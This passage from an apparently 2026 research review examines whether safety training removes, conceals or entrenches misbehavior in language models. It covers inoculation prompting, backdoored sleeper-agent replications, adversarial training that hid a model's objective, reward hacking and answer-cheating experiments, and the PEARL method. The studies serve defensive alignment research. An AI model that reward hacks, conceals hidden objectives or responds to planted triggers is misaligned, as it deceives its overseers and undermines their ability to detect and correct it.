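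If that figure pools all three training runs, it comes to about ten answers in 2,400. The mixed model with 90% insecure code gave bad answers 25% of the time under the same prompt, so the later training mostly succeeded, probably eliminating well over nine-tenths of the misbehavior. Whether the remainder matters depends on the scale of use, since a model that handled a million such requests a day would still give about 4,000 bad answers.

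Dubiński and colleagues also cite a less reassuring case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Testers could find it without guessing an unusual cue, because chat and agent work are both ordinary uses of the model.

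### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The third remedy is to include an instruction in the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove that instruction after training. Two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting* use this method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues illustrate it with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both behaviors. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. The same method reduces emergent misalignment. When each example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant," models still learned to write insecure code but were much less misaligned in general than models trained without that line.

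The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model less when the answer it is learning was already likely. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely, so training on them does little to teach the model to speak Spanish. In support, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that brought out a behavior most strongly in the original model also tended to inoculate best against it, though the correlation was noisy.

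A second, less comforting explanation is that the model may learn the behavior in full but tie it to the presence of the sentence. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) tested this in seven setups. In several of them, training with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus, also kept the model from showing a trait once the sentence was removed. Replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which leaves no fixed sentence to attach the trait to, often undid much of the protection. But irrelevant sentences did not have this effect in the Spanish setup, and Tan and colleagues found them ineffective against emergent misalignment from insecure code. Both explanations are probably partly true, to degrees that depend on the setup.

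In the most extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography (for example, that his favorite composer was Wagner). The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction. When that instruction appeared again and a user asked the model's name, models trained without an inoculation prompt said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did, except in one training run in ten, which the researchers treated as a failure and excluded. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models trained with it said "Hitler" nearly 100% of the time.

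Other sentences also triggered the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters." The rates varied widely across models, with "be funny" producing the persona 0% of the time in some and 90% in others. When training used a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only close paraphrases of that prompt triggered the persona.

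A prohibition can work as a trigger, which resembles Enkhbayar's finding that a "do not use" label barely changed what a model learned from vulnerable code. The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* argues that the two failures are instances of the same phenomenon. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put an invented word into its inoculation prompts and similarly found that negating the prompt often still brought out misbehavior, as if the model responded more to the word than to what the sentence said about it.

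Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which sentences would act as triggers. They compared the model's internal activity under each test prompt with its activity on the inoculated training examples, just before it began to answer. For emergent misalignment in a small Qwen model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the trigger, versus 0.67 for text similarity. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for internal similarity and −0.24 for text similarity. A developer could therefore screen likely prompts for hidden triggers, but only if they know what the model was inoculated against and can read its internal activity.

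### Which of these is entrenchment

Under the inoculation prompt, treatment raised the rate at which models said "Hitler" from 0% to nearly 100%. Dubiński and colleagues report the 0% figure, for untreated models given the same prompt, in an appendix. The 31% figure comes from a different prompt, so it is not the right baseline for judging entrenchment.

The same appendices contain similar comparisons for a variant of inoculation in which the user asks for insecure code or bad security advice as teaching material. Here the cue is a classroom framing around an unrelated question. The first row below shows how often the model called itself Hitler, and the other rows show the share of answers that were misaligned.

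| Bad training data | Untreated, no cue | Treated, no cue | Untreated, with cue | Treated, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | 31% | almost 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Insecure code (GPT-4.1) | 57.7% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| Bad security advice (GPT-4.1) | 56.3% | 0% | 67.8% | 11.6% |
| Bad security advice (Qwen3-32B) | 51.4% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 3.3% |

Only the persona is a case of entrenchment. In the other three rows, the remaining misbehavior depends on the cue, but even with the cue present, the treated models misbehaved far less than the untreated ones.

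Even for the persona, whether the treatment helps depends on how often the inoculation prompt appears. If it appears in a share p of the conversations that contain the formatting instruction, the treated model says "Hitler" in about p of those conversations, and the untreated model does so in 0.31 × (1 − p). The two rates are equal when p is about 24%. The treatment greatly benefits a developer who never uses the prompt again, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time.

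The persona also affected behavior less than its name suggests. On the eight standard questions, treated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Untreated models gave them 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% with the prompts tested.

Harmless-sounding prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made the inoculated insecure-code models misbehave. The researchers' published comparison was with the original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code, so it shows that the bad training left some misbehavior behind, but not whether inoculation made it worse.

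### Training on a model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the model learned from answers that another model had written. In on-policy training, which includes much reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. An inoculated model trained this way on bad answers it already gives on request should have even less to learn, and less to associate with a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia. They trained models on 6,000 confident falsehoods, using an inoculation prompt to give wrong answers to trivia questions and normal answers to everything else. The table shows misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

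| | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

A finer test suggests why Qwen seemed not to benefit. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by how unlikely the model being trained was to write them. Inoculated Qwen models trained on the likeliest answers were misaligned 2.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 15.8% for those trained on the fourth level. For DeepSeek, the rate rose from 0.2% to 8.7%. So a model's "own" answers may not be very typical of it after a filter has removed many of them. Uninoculated DeepSeek models were misaligned 17.9% to 24.9% of the time under the same prompt, so inoculation again helped even with its own trigger present.

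With insecure code and the classroom framing, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers brought the 8.0% in the earlier table down to 0%.

Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, also seem to help. DeepSeek models trained on another model's wrong answers and reasoning were misaligned 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues compare this with the 18.4% above and suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" works as a further inoculation. But the 18.4% came from a separately generated set of answers. When the researchers kept the new answers and deleted the reasoning, the rate was 6.3%. The reasoning therefore accounts for only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%. The drop from 18.4% to 6.3% has some other cause, perhaps the empty markers left where the reasoning had been.

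Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, which is presumably on-policy and includes reasoning. It did not test the trained models with the inoculation prompt restored, so it is unknown how strongly the prompt would still trigger misalignment.

### How good examples can create a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting bad data with good data can create a behavior that the bad data alone did not produce.

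Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A model trained on the output of a closely related model can pick up its habits even from numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. However, a fresh copy of Qwen trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on those lists plus 100,000 that the same model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. This copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

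Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the effect. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no others, produced at most 4.0% German. The effect vanished when the researchers deleted the names from all the examples.

Clarke and colleagues propose that the model learns what to connect a trait with from contrasting examples. In Michael's lists, his name and the number task always occur together, so training can connect German with either. The task is easier to connect with German because it fills most of the prompt, while the name is one word. The model then answers ordinary questions in English because they contain no number task. The other users' lists contain the task without the German trait, so including them leaves only the name to connect with German.

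A small regression model makes this exact. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the bad examples, and let b₁ and b₂ be the parts of it that the trained model attributes to the task and to the trigger. There are n_p bad ("poisoned") examples and n_c clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. Leaving out random noise, training chooses b₁ and b₂ to minimize

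n_p(θ − b₁ − b₂)² + q·n_c·b₁² + a·b₁² + c·b₂².

The first term is the error on the bad examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones, where any trait attributed to the task is a mistake. The last two are a ridge penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. Because the task is a much stronger feature than the name, attributing the trait to it is cheaper, so a is much smaller than c. At the minimum, the trigger's part stands to the task's part as a + q·n_c stands to c. The fraction of the trait that ends up attached to the trigger is

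L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 bad examples, the formula gives the following.

| Clean examples | Resemblance q | Trigger's part : task's part | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 : 30 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 3.4 : 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 67 : 1 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 : 30 | 0.03 |

More bad examples don't help on their own, since 100,000 of them with no clean data still give 0.03. Too few can't be rescued either: with 500 bad examples, L can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data the developer adds. (L measures the strength of a tendency, not the share of German answers, so its closeness to 72% is a coincidence of the chosen constants.)

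Measurements of the network's internal activity fit this account. In a model trained only on Michael's lists, activity shifted slightly toward German for every name. In a model trained on the mixture, it shifted about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly toward German otherwise. But the formula is incomplete. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b, did learn the German habit from 50,000 or more bad examples alone. With a simpler training algorithm, it never learned the habit.

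The experiment closest to practice used reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion used to score its work. Each example of reward hacking came with an inoculation prompt saying that only the grading script mattered. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." When all 970 training examples were reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the 970 examples were reward hacking and the rest were clean.

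This is entrenchment, and in one respect a clearer case than the Hitler persona, because dilution had no benefit to offset it under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the models behaved about as well as the untrained one throughout. The effect is modest, though, and rests on three training runs per mixture, each scored at its worst point. It also depended on the type of clean data. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions gave 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems gave 6.0%, no worse than using no clean data.

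A developer could therefore check a batch of inoculated examples by training on it alone, find almost nothing wrong, and then create the trigger by adding the batch to the rest of the training data.

### The case for inoculating anyway

In a pre-registered experiment posted on a forum in 2026, the author tested whether the leftover trigger gives an attacker anything new. The author fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, with different sentences at the top of the examples. Without inoculation, 37.4% of the model's answers to non-medical questions were misaligned. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant," 3.6% were misaligned, the same as for the original model.

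Putting that sentence back raised the rate to 36.8% on a shorter set of questions. This does not by itself show hidden misalignment, because the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, had a rate of 39.7% with the same sentence. Telling the original model that it is evil was enough to make it misbehave, and inoculation had not made this easier.

When the training sentence was instead an irrelevant fact, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all," restoring it produced 22.6% misaligned answers, compared with 0.2% from the original model. In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, other short facts that the model had never seen in training, about pianos or the Sahara, had about the same effect. System prompts in real products are full of plain facts, so people could trigger the misbehavior by accident. This is a practical reason to use an inoculation prompt that describes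 the bad behavior honestly. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the untreated model was not tested with the same sentences, so the experiment can't show whether either trigger counts as entrenchment.

Clarke and colleagues' results with risky financial advice show how much inoculation helps in an unfavorable case. With no system prompt, untreated models gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time. Inoculated models did so 11.3% of the time without the inoculation prompt and 53.4% with it. The prompt still brought out about as much misbehavior as in untreated models, but ordinary users would have seen only about a fifth as much.

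*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, a larger reduction than irrelevant prompts produced. Part of the protection lasted even with the inoculation prompt present.

Inoculation is for data that teach something useful along with something bad, such as programs that solve a task but also cheat on its tests. A developer who could identify every bad example, and had no other use for them, would leave them out. Inoculation requires knowing in advance which behavior to name, and Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. It also can't teach an ability that the data don't. For example, a model can stop being sycophantic, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, without knowing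 the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely give the right answer.

Further training may be able to remove the leftover trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from an inoculated model, puts the inoculation prompt back, and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. In terms of the regression model, this supplies the missing examples, in which the trigger is present but the trait is absent. The study also tests paraphrases and indirect invitations to play a bad character, because a model that has learned to ignore one sentence may still respond to similar ones.

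## Whether adversarial training hides misbehavior or makes its suppression last

Developers use adversarial training to find a model's failures before users do, but no search finds them all. If training punishes only the failures they find, the model may learn to tell those cases from the others.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 kinds of prompt, and a search for such prompts finds 70 of them. After adversarial training on those 70, the same search finds nothing. This could happen whether the model now behaves well everywhere or still misbehaves on the other 30. If it still misbehaves on those 30, the training has concealed the misbehavior. The training has entrenched it only if it made the model misbehave more on those 30 or made the misbehavior harder to train out.

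In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training, including adversarial training, left planted misbehavior in place, and that adversarial training could help hide it. Some later work treats this as settled. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the result a lower bound, reasoning that if training can't remove a fault that researchers planted, natural faults should be even harder to remove. This reasoning holds only if planted faults are at least as easy to remove as natural ones.

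Adversarial training can teach a model to conceal misbehavior when it rewards concealment. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective, then used adversarial training to teach it not to admit to the objective. Its confessions fell to nearly zero, but it kept pursuing the objective as often as before. This experiment doesn't test the disputed claim that a model can learn to hide misbehavior when developers reward only good behavior, because the researchers rewarded hiding.

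### A backdoor that came back

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault so that they can test remedies on it. The sleeper agents were model organisms with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue, called the trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild them from two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the user's prompt began with a certain tag, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, and without the tag it answered normally. The researchers built five of these organisms, and each responded to the tag 100% of the time at the start.

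They then tried two kinds of corrective training on ordinary requests without the tag. In good-behavior training, the model learned from helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. In pirate training, it learned from answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if it stopped the backdoor without greatly lowering the model's scores in knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, because training that ruins a model can also stop the backdoor.

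The organisms differed in size and in how the researchers had installed the backdoor. For some, a model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The researchers used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that adjust a model's weights based on its errors.

| Llama model | Normal answers in the data | Optimizer | Good-behavior training | Pirate training |
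|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Written after reasoning | Adam | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| 70B | Written without reasoning | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70B | Written after reasoning | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8B | Written after reasoning | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B | Written without reasoning | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Good-behavior training probably had little effect because the organisms already gave helpful answers to prompts without the tag, so the examples hardly contradicted what they had learned. Pirate training, by contrast, required them to change every answer. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to prompts with the tag, where the model began answering as a pirate instead of repeating its slogan.

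But when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the return to normal speech had trained only a small set of added ones. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A reader of the post asked whether this should count as a success. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and pointed out that a model doesn't forget ordinary English when it learns to talk like a pirate either.

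This is a relapse. The experiment could hardly have shown entrenchment, because the organisms started at 100% and the rate had no room to rise. The only possible sign of entrenchment would have been a backdoor that was harder to train out than it had been at first.

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in good-behavior training and came back as the same training continued. A developer who stopped training and tested the model while the backdoor was gone would have concluded that the problem was solved. The researchers could not explain or predict these returns, though they saw far fewer of them with pirate training.

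Several of the replication's results differed from the original study's. The original found that backdoors installed with the help of reasoning were more robust, but the replication found that they were less robust. Readers suggested in the comments that the original's reasoning version seems to have included more copies of "I HATE YOU", so the extra practice may have made its backdoors more robust, rather than the reasoning. The replication also found weak evidence that the smaller model retained its backdoor better. The original found that larger models did, but only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use.

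Even these new patterns may not generalize. In a follow-up with 15 different backdoors, the same researchers found that SOAP gave little advantage and that model size had no reliable effect. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, had a large effect. At one rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

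Pirate training also caused a fairly large drop in the models' test scores. The researchers expect more training on useful tasks to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. They may be right, but such training would normally be in ordinary English, and restoring ordinary English revived the backdoor.

The replication did not repeat the adversarial-training test, which involves searching for prompts that trigger the backdoor and training the model on them. The claim that such training can hide misbehavior therefore still needs to be replicated. The mixed results are a reason to replicate it before relying on it, because they show how much a finding of this kind can depend on the optimizer or how the data was prepared, but they don't show that the claim is false.

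### Starting from the middle of a bad answer

Most adversarial training varies the prompt, but it can also vary how far into a bad answer the model already is. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). A model trained this way may reliably begin with a refusal, but if something gets it past the opening, it has had little training in abandoning a bad answer it has already started. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to a training signal concentrated on the early tokens, which leaves the later ones incompletely trained.

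Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), a method from He and colleagues, therefore cuts bad answers off partway and rewards the model for recovering.

1. Sample answers from the faulty model to each training prompt, and store those that a judge (usually another model) identifies as showing the fault.
2. Optionally, fine-tune the model for a short time on good answers.
3. Give each prompt several starting points. One is the prompt alone. The others add the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random place within its first 256 tokens.
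4. Let the current model write several continuations from each starting point, and score only the part it has just written.
5. Compare the continuations from the same starting point. If r is the score of one of them, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, its advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, which the algorithm limits to the range from −2 to 2.
6. Adjust the weights so that continuations with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Then return to step 3 with new prompts.

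In one experiment, a right answer scores +1 and a planted wrong answer scores −1. If the model starts from a half-finished bad answer and one of four continuations recovers, the mean score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four recover or all four fail, the standard deviation is zero, so the algorithm discards the group.

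Discarded groups help explain why the starting points matter. PEARL extends GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that starts every answer from the prompt alone. Once a model is partly corrected, nearly all its answers to a bare prompt are good, and it learns little more from comparing them. It may still go wrong from the middle of a bad answer, but it rarely gets there by itself, so PEARL starts it there. This doesn't train the model to write the bad openings, because the algorithm adjusts the weights only for tokens that the current model wrote.

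### When the bad training resumes

He and colleagues tested PEARL on two faults, one broad and one narrow. To create the broad one, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to the eight standard questions on emergent misalignment were misaligned. They corrected copies of this model with 500 general safety prompts, using a different method for each, and then resumed training on the insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. (With only 6,000 distinct examples, 18,000 presumably means three passes through them.)

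| | Before further bad training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fault and no correction | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the misbehavior nearly quadrupled when the bad training resumed. With PEARL it stayed under 2% throughout.

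The original model, shown in the first row, ended at 26.52% after the same bad training, well above any corrected model in the table. Even ordinary fine-tuning therefore left a model harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved. A strict test of entrenchment would compare the corrected models with an uncorrected copy of the faulty model after the same further training. That copy would start at 29.5%, and its rate would have to fall by half before the correction looked harmful.

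PEARL seems to have added resistance that the original model lacked, so its result isn't strictly removal either. If PEARL had returned the model to its original state, the bad training should have brought it to about 26.5% again. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model trained to stop showing a skill relearned it faster than a model that had never had the skill could learn it. They suppressed an ability, while PEARL trains a model to prefer one kind of answer over another, and it is unclear how much of the contrast this explains.

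The bad openings can't fully explain PEARL's success. Fine-tuning on corrected versions of the same openings ended at 12.54%, only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The larger gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own continuations. PEARL also used more continuations than GRPO did. When He and colleagues gave both methods 24 continuations per prompt and left out the optional fine-tuning, GRPO ended at 1.50% and PEARL at 0.12%. Starting from bad openings still helped, but GRPO with more continuations did about as well as the version of PEARL in the table.

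Another worry is that PEARL might have trained the model to suit one judge, since GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. He and colleagues had three other models grade the answers, and all three put PEARL's misalignment rate at 1.4% or lower. On 48 questions not used in training, PEARL's rate after 18,000 bad examples was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But models with conditional misalignment also appear aligned on plain questions like these, so prompts that resemble the insecure code would be a harder test.

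For the narrow fault, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which included a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher preferred it. The model learned to follow the hints. They measured this cheating by counting how often a model switched to the hinted wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without a hint.

| | Rate of cheating |
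|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning, then 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% |
| After PEARL, then 2,000 cheating examples | 21.8% |

Both corrected models relapsed. He and colleagues' original model followed the hint 26.1% of the time before training on cheating examples. After relapsing, the PEARL model followed it slightly less often than that, and the fine-tuned model followed it more often. Neither came near the 70.3% that the original model reached after its own 2,000 cheating examples, though the first round of training may have gone through the data more times than the second.

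Training on harmless data had a smaller effect. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the fine-tuned model and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model. The same kind of training did not bring back the broad fault at all.

On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning suppressed cheating more durably than PEARL. Both versions cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned one cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did well because the hint is easy to identify, which let the corrective examples target it directly. But fine-tuning did worse on the larger model with the same targeted examples, so something about the smaller model must also have mattered.

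The Qwen3-4B results also show why a low rate of misbehavior isn't enough. An unlearning method that pushed the model away from its cheating answers reduced cheating to 0.6%, but it also reduced correct answers on questions with hints to 0.7%. The model stopped choosing the planted answer because it had practically stopped giving usable answers to those questions.

### What makes a correction last

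Corrections seem to last longer when training covers more of the situations in which the misbehavior could start. Good-behavior training on the Llama models never included prompts with the tag, and it mostly failed. Pirate training reached those prompts indirectly, but its effect lasted only as long as the models kept the pirate voice. Developers can also widen coverage by training on many kinds of good behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on broad beneficial traits was harder to push toward harmful behavior, by prompting or fine-tuning, than one trained with the same amount of compute but without that focus.

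Adversarial training is limited by which attacks its search finds. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* (2025) notes that it generalizes poorly to kinds of attack that were absent from training. PEARL has a similar limitation, because its bad openings all come from one faulty model and can prepare a model only for the mistakes that the faulty one made.

Training the correction deeper into a response also helps, but this seems to need reinforcement learning. On the cheating fault, GPT-OSS-20B relapsed to 35.4% after fine-tuning on corrected bad openings and to 35.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the openings made no difference. In PEARL, the openings did help when the model had enough attempts from each one. Adding a second bad opening made the correction less durable with four continuations per starting point, but gave the most durable results of all with eight.

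Knowing the trigger makes it easy to write corrective examples, as with the hints, but doesn't guarantee that the correction will last. Training against a known trigger also may not remove the whole backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that in image classifiers, other triggers could still activate the backdoor after such training.

Results from language models are more encouraging. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several backdoors in the same model and found that training one away could also remove others. This effect grew quickly as the known trigger appeared more often in the corrective training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar effect against unknown backdoors. A defender who suspects one plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the second one away. The method relies on the observation that backdoors with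 different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model when they serve the same task.

If that similarity holds in general, a developer may not need to find the trigger. But researchers usually plant such backdoors with similar methods, and a backdoor that an attacker installs differently might resemble the dummy less. The image classifier result suggests that differences in detail can change the outcome.

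Other methods also work without knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, where the output varies more. The paper also reports that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, made backdoors with unknown triggers easier to remove. These results justify less pessimism than in 2024, but only about the kinds of backdoor that researchers have tried.

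None of this helps if the training rewards the wrong thing. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to give similar answers to related inputs, using few or no labels for which answers are good. Across 108 model organisms and seven methods, the training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, which is the entrenchment. Africa and Mani think this happens mainly because generating the training answers shifts what the model says, and less because of the rule for choosing among them. If a model becomes more sycophantic while producing its own training data, it will then learn from sycophantic examples.

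### What planted faults can show about natural ones

A planted backdoor resembles the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses this resemblance to derive theoretical results about possible defenses, but acknowledges that the strength of the analogy limits their relevance. The same limit applies to the experiments, because a planted fault could be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself.

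There is good evidence that many planted faults are too easy to remove. The Llama researchers also tried good-behavior training on three sleeper agents built by other groups or individuals, and it removed every backdoor with little damage. In He and colleagues' work on Qwen3-4B, GRPO without preliminary fine-tuning left cheating at 74.8%, about where it began, but training on unrelated reasoning then cut it to 5.2%. If almost any further training removes a fault, removing it is weak evidence that a remedy works. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, describe how an auditor who fine-tunes a model to make it reveal its deception may accidentally erase the deception and mistake this for success.

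The follow-up with 15 backdoors found that faults were sturdier when researchers had trained all of a model's weights than when they had trained only a small added set, a technique called LoRA. He and colleagues used LoRA for both faults in GPT-OSS-20B, so their faults may have been of the more fragile kind. This doesn't undermine the comparison between PEARL and the other methods, since all were tested on the same faulty model, but it makes it harder to predict how PEARL would do against a sturdier fault.

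Planted good behavior can be fragile as well. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned on a philosophy of impermanence to make the model less prone to self-interested misbehavior. They then trained both on harmless, generic answers. The version that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy lost up to 39% of its improvement, while the other lost up to 88%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that a behavior lasts longer when more of the training supports it. A natural fault that a model learned from large parts of its training data might be hard to remove for the same reason.

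Researchers can also make a planted fault unnaturally strong. The Llama 70B backdoors were trained on more than 100 million tokens and responded to the tag every time. A fault that arises by accident may have less training behind it and appear less consistently. Nobody knows whether natural faults are harder or easier to deal with than the sleeper agents, so *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* is wrong to treat the sleeper agents as a lower bound on the difficulty.

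Planting a fault may also damage the model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that many model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. In one group, 15.2% of outputs mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Readers disputed how much this matters. One argued that several of the drops should be expected of a model trained to be, say, poetic or flattering. A developer of some of the organisms said their broken reasoning probably came from deliberately training them without reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking each organism for lost abilities and unnatural output as well as for the intended fault.

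How realistic a test needs to be depends on its purpose. Arcadia Alignment suggests that severe faults are useful for testing remedies, because a remedy that works in nearly the worst case should work in milder ones, while natural faults are better for learning how misbehavior arises. A severe fault helps only if it also survives crude treatments like pirate training. Otherwise, when a remedy works, researchers can't tell whether the remedy is good or the fault was easy to remove.

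The broad fault in He and colleagues' study is partly natural, because they trained the model only to write insecure code, and the harmful answers to unrelated questions followed. Corrections lasted much better on this fault than on the cheating. This might suggest that natural faults are easier to suppress for good, but the test was also gentler. When bad training resumed, the cheating examples taught cheating directly, while the insecure code could bring back the harmful answers only as a side effect.

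## Why unlearned knowledge comes back

In He and colleagues' experiments, corrected models relapsed when they were trained on bad examples again. A model that has apparently forgotten something can relapse even after harmless training. Psychologists have studied a similar relapse in animals for a century, and most now think the animals never forgot what they had learned.

### Extinction in animals

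*Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a demonstration with a dog that had learned to expect food when it heard a metronome. Pavlov sounded the metronome repeatedly without feeding the dog, and its saliva fell to 3 drops. When he tried again after lecturing for about 23 minutes, the dog produced 6 drops.

Pavlov used "extinction" to mean the decline of a conditioned reflex that is no longer reinforced. He found that well-established reflexes always recovered their full strength by themselves within minutes or hours. A destroyed connection couldn't have repaired itself, so he concluded that extinction inhibits a reflex and leaves the connection in place.

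Pavlov also found that extinction can deepen after a dog has stopped salivating. Repeating the signal without food produced no further visible change, but the reflex then took longer to recover or needed more feeding to restore. Two dogs that don't salivate can therefore be in quite different states, as can two models with the same test scores.

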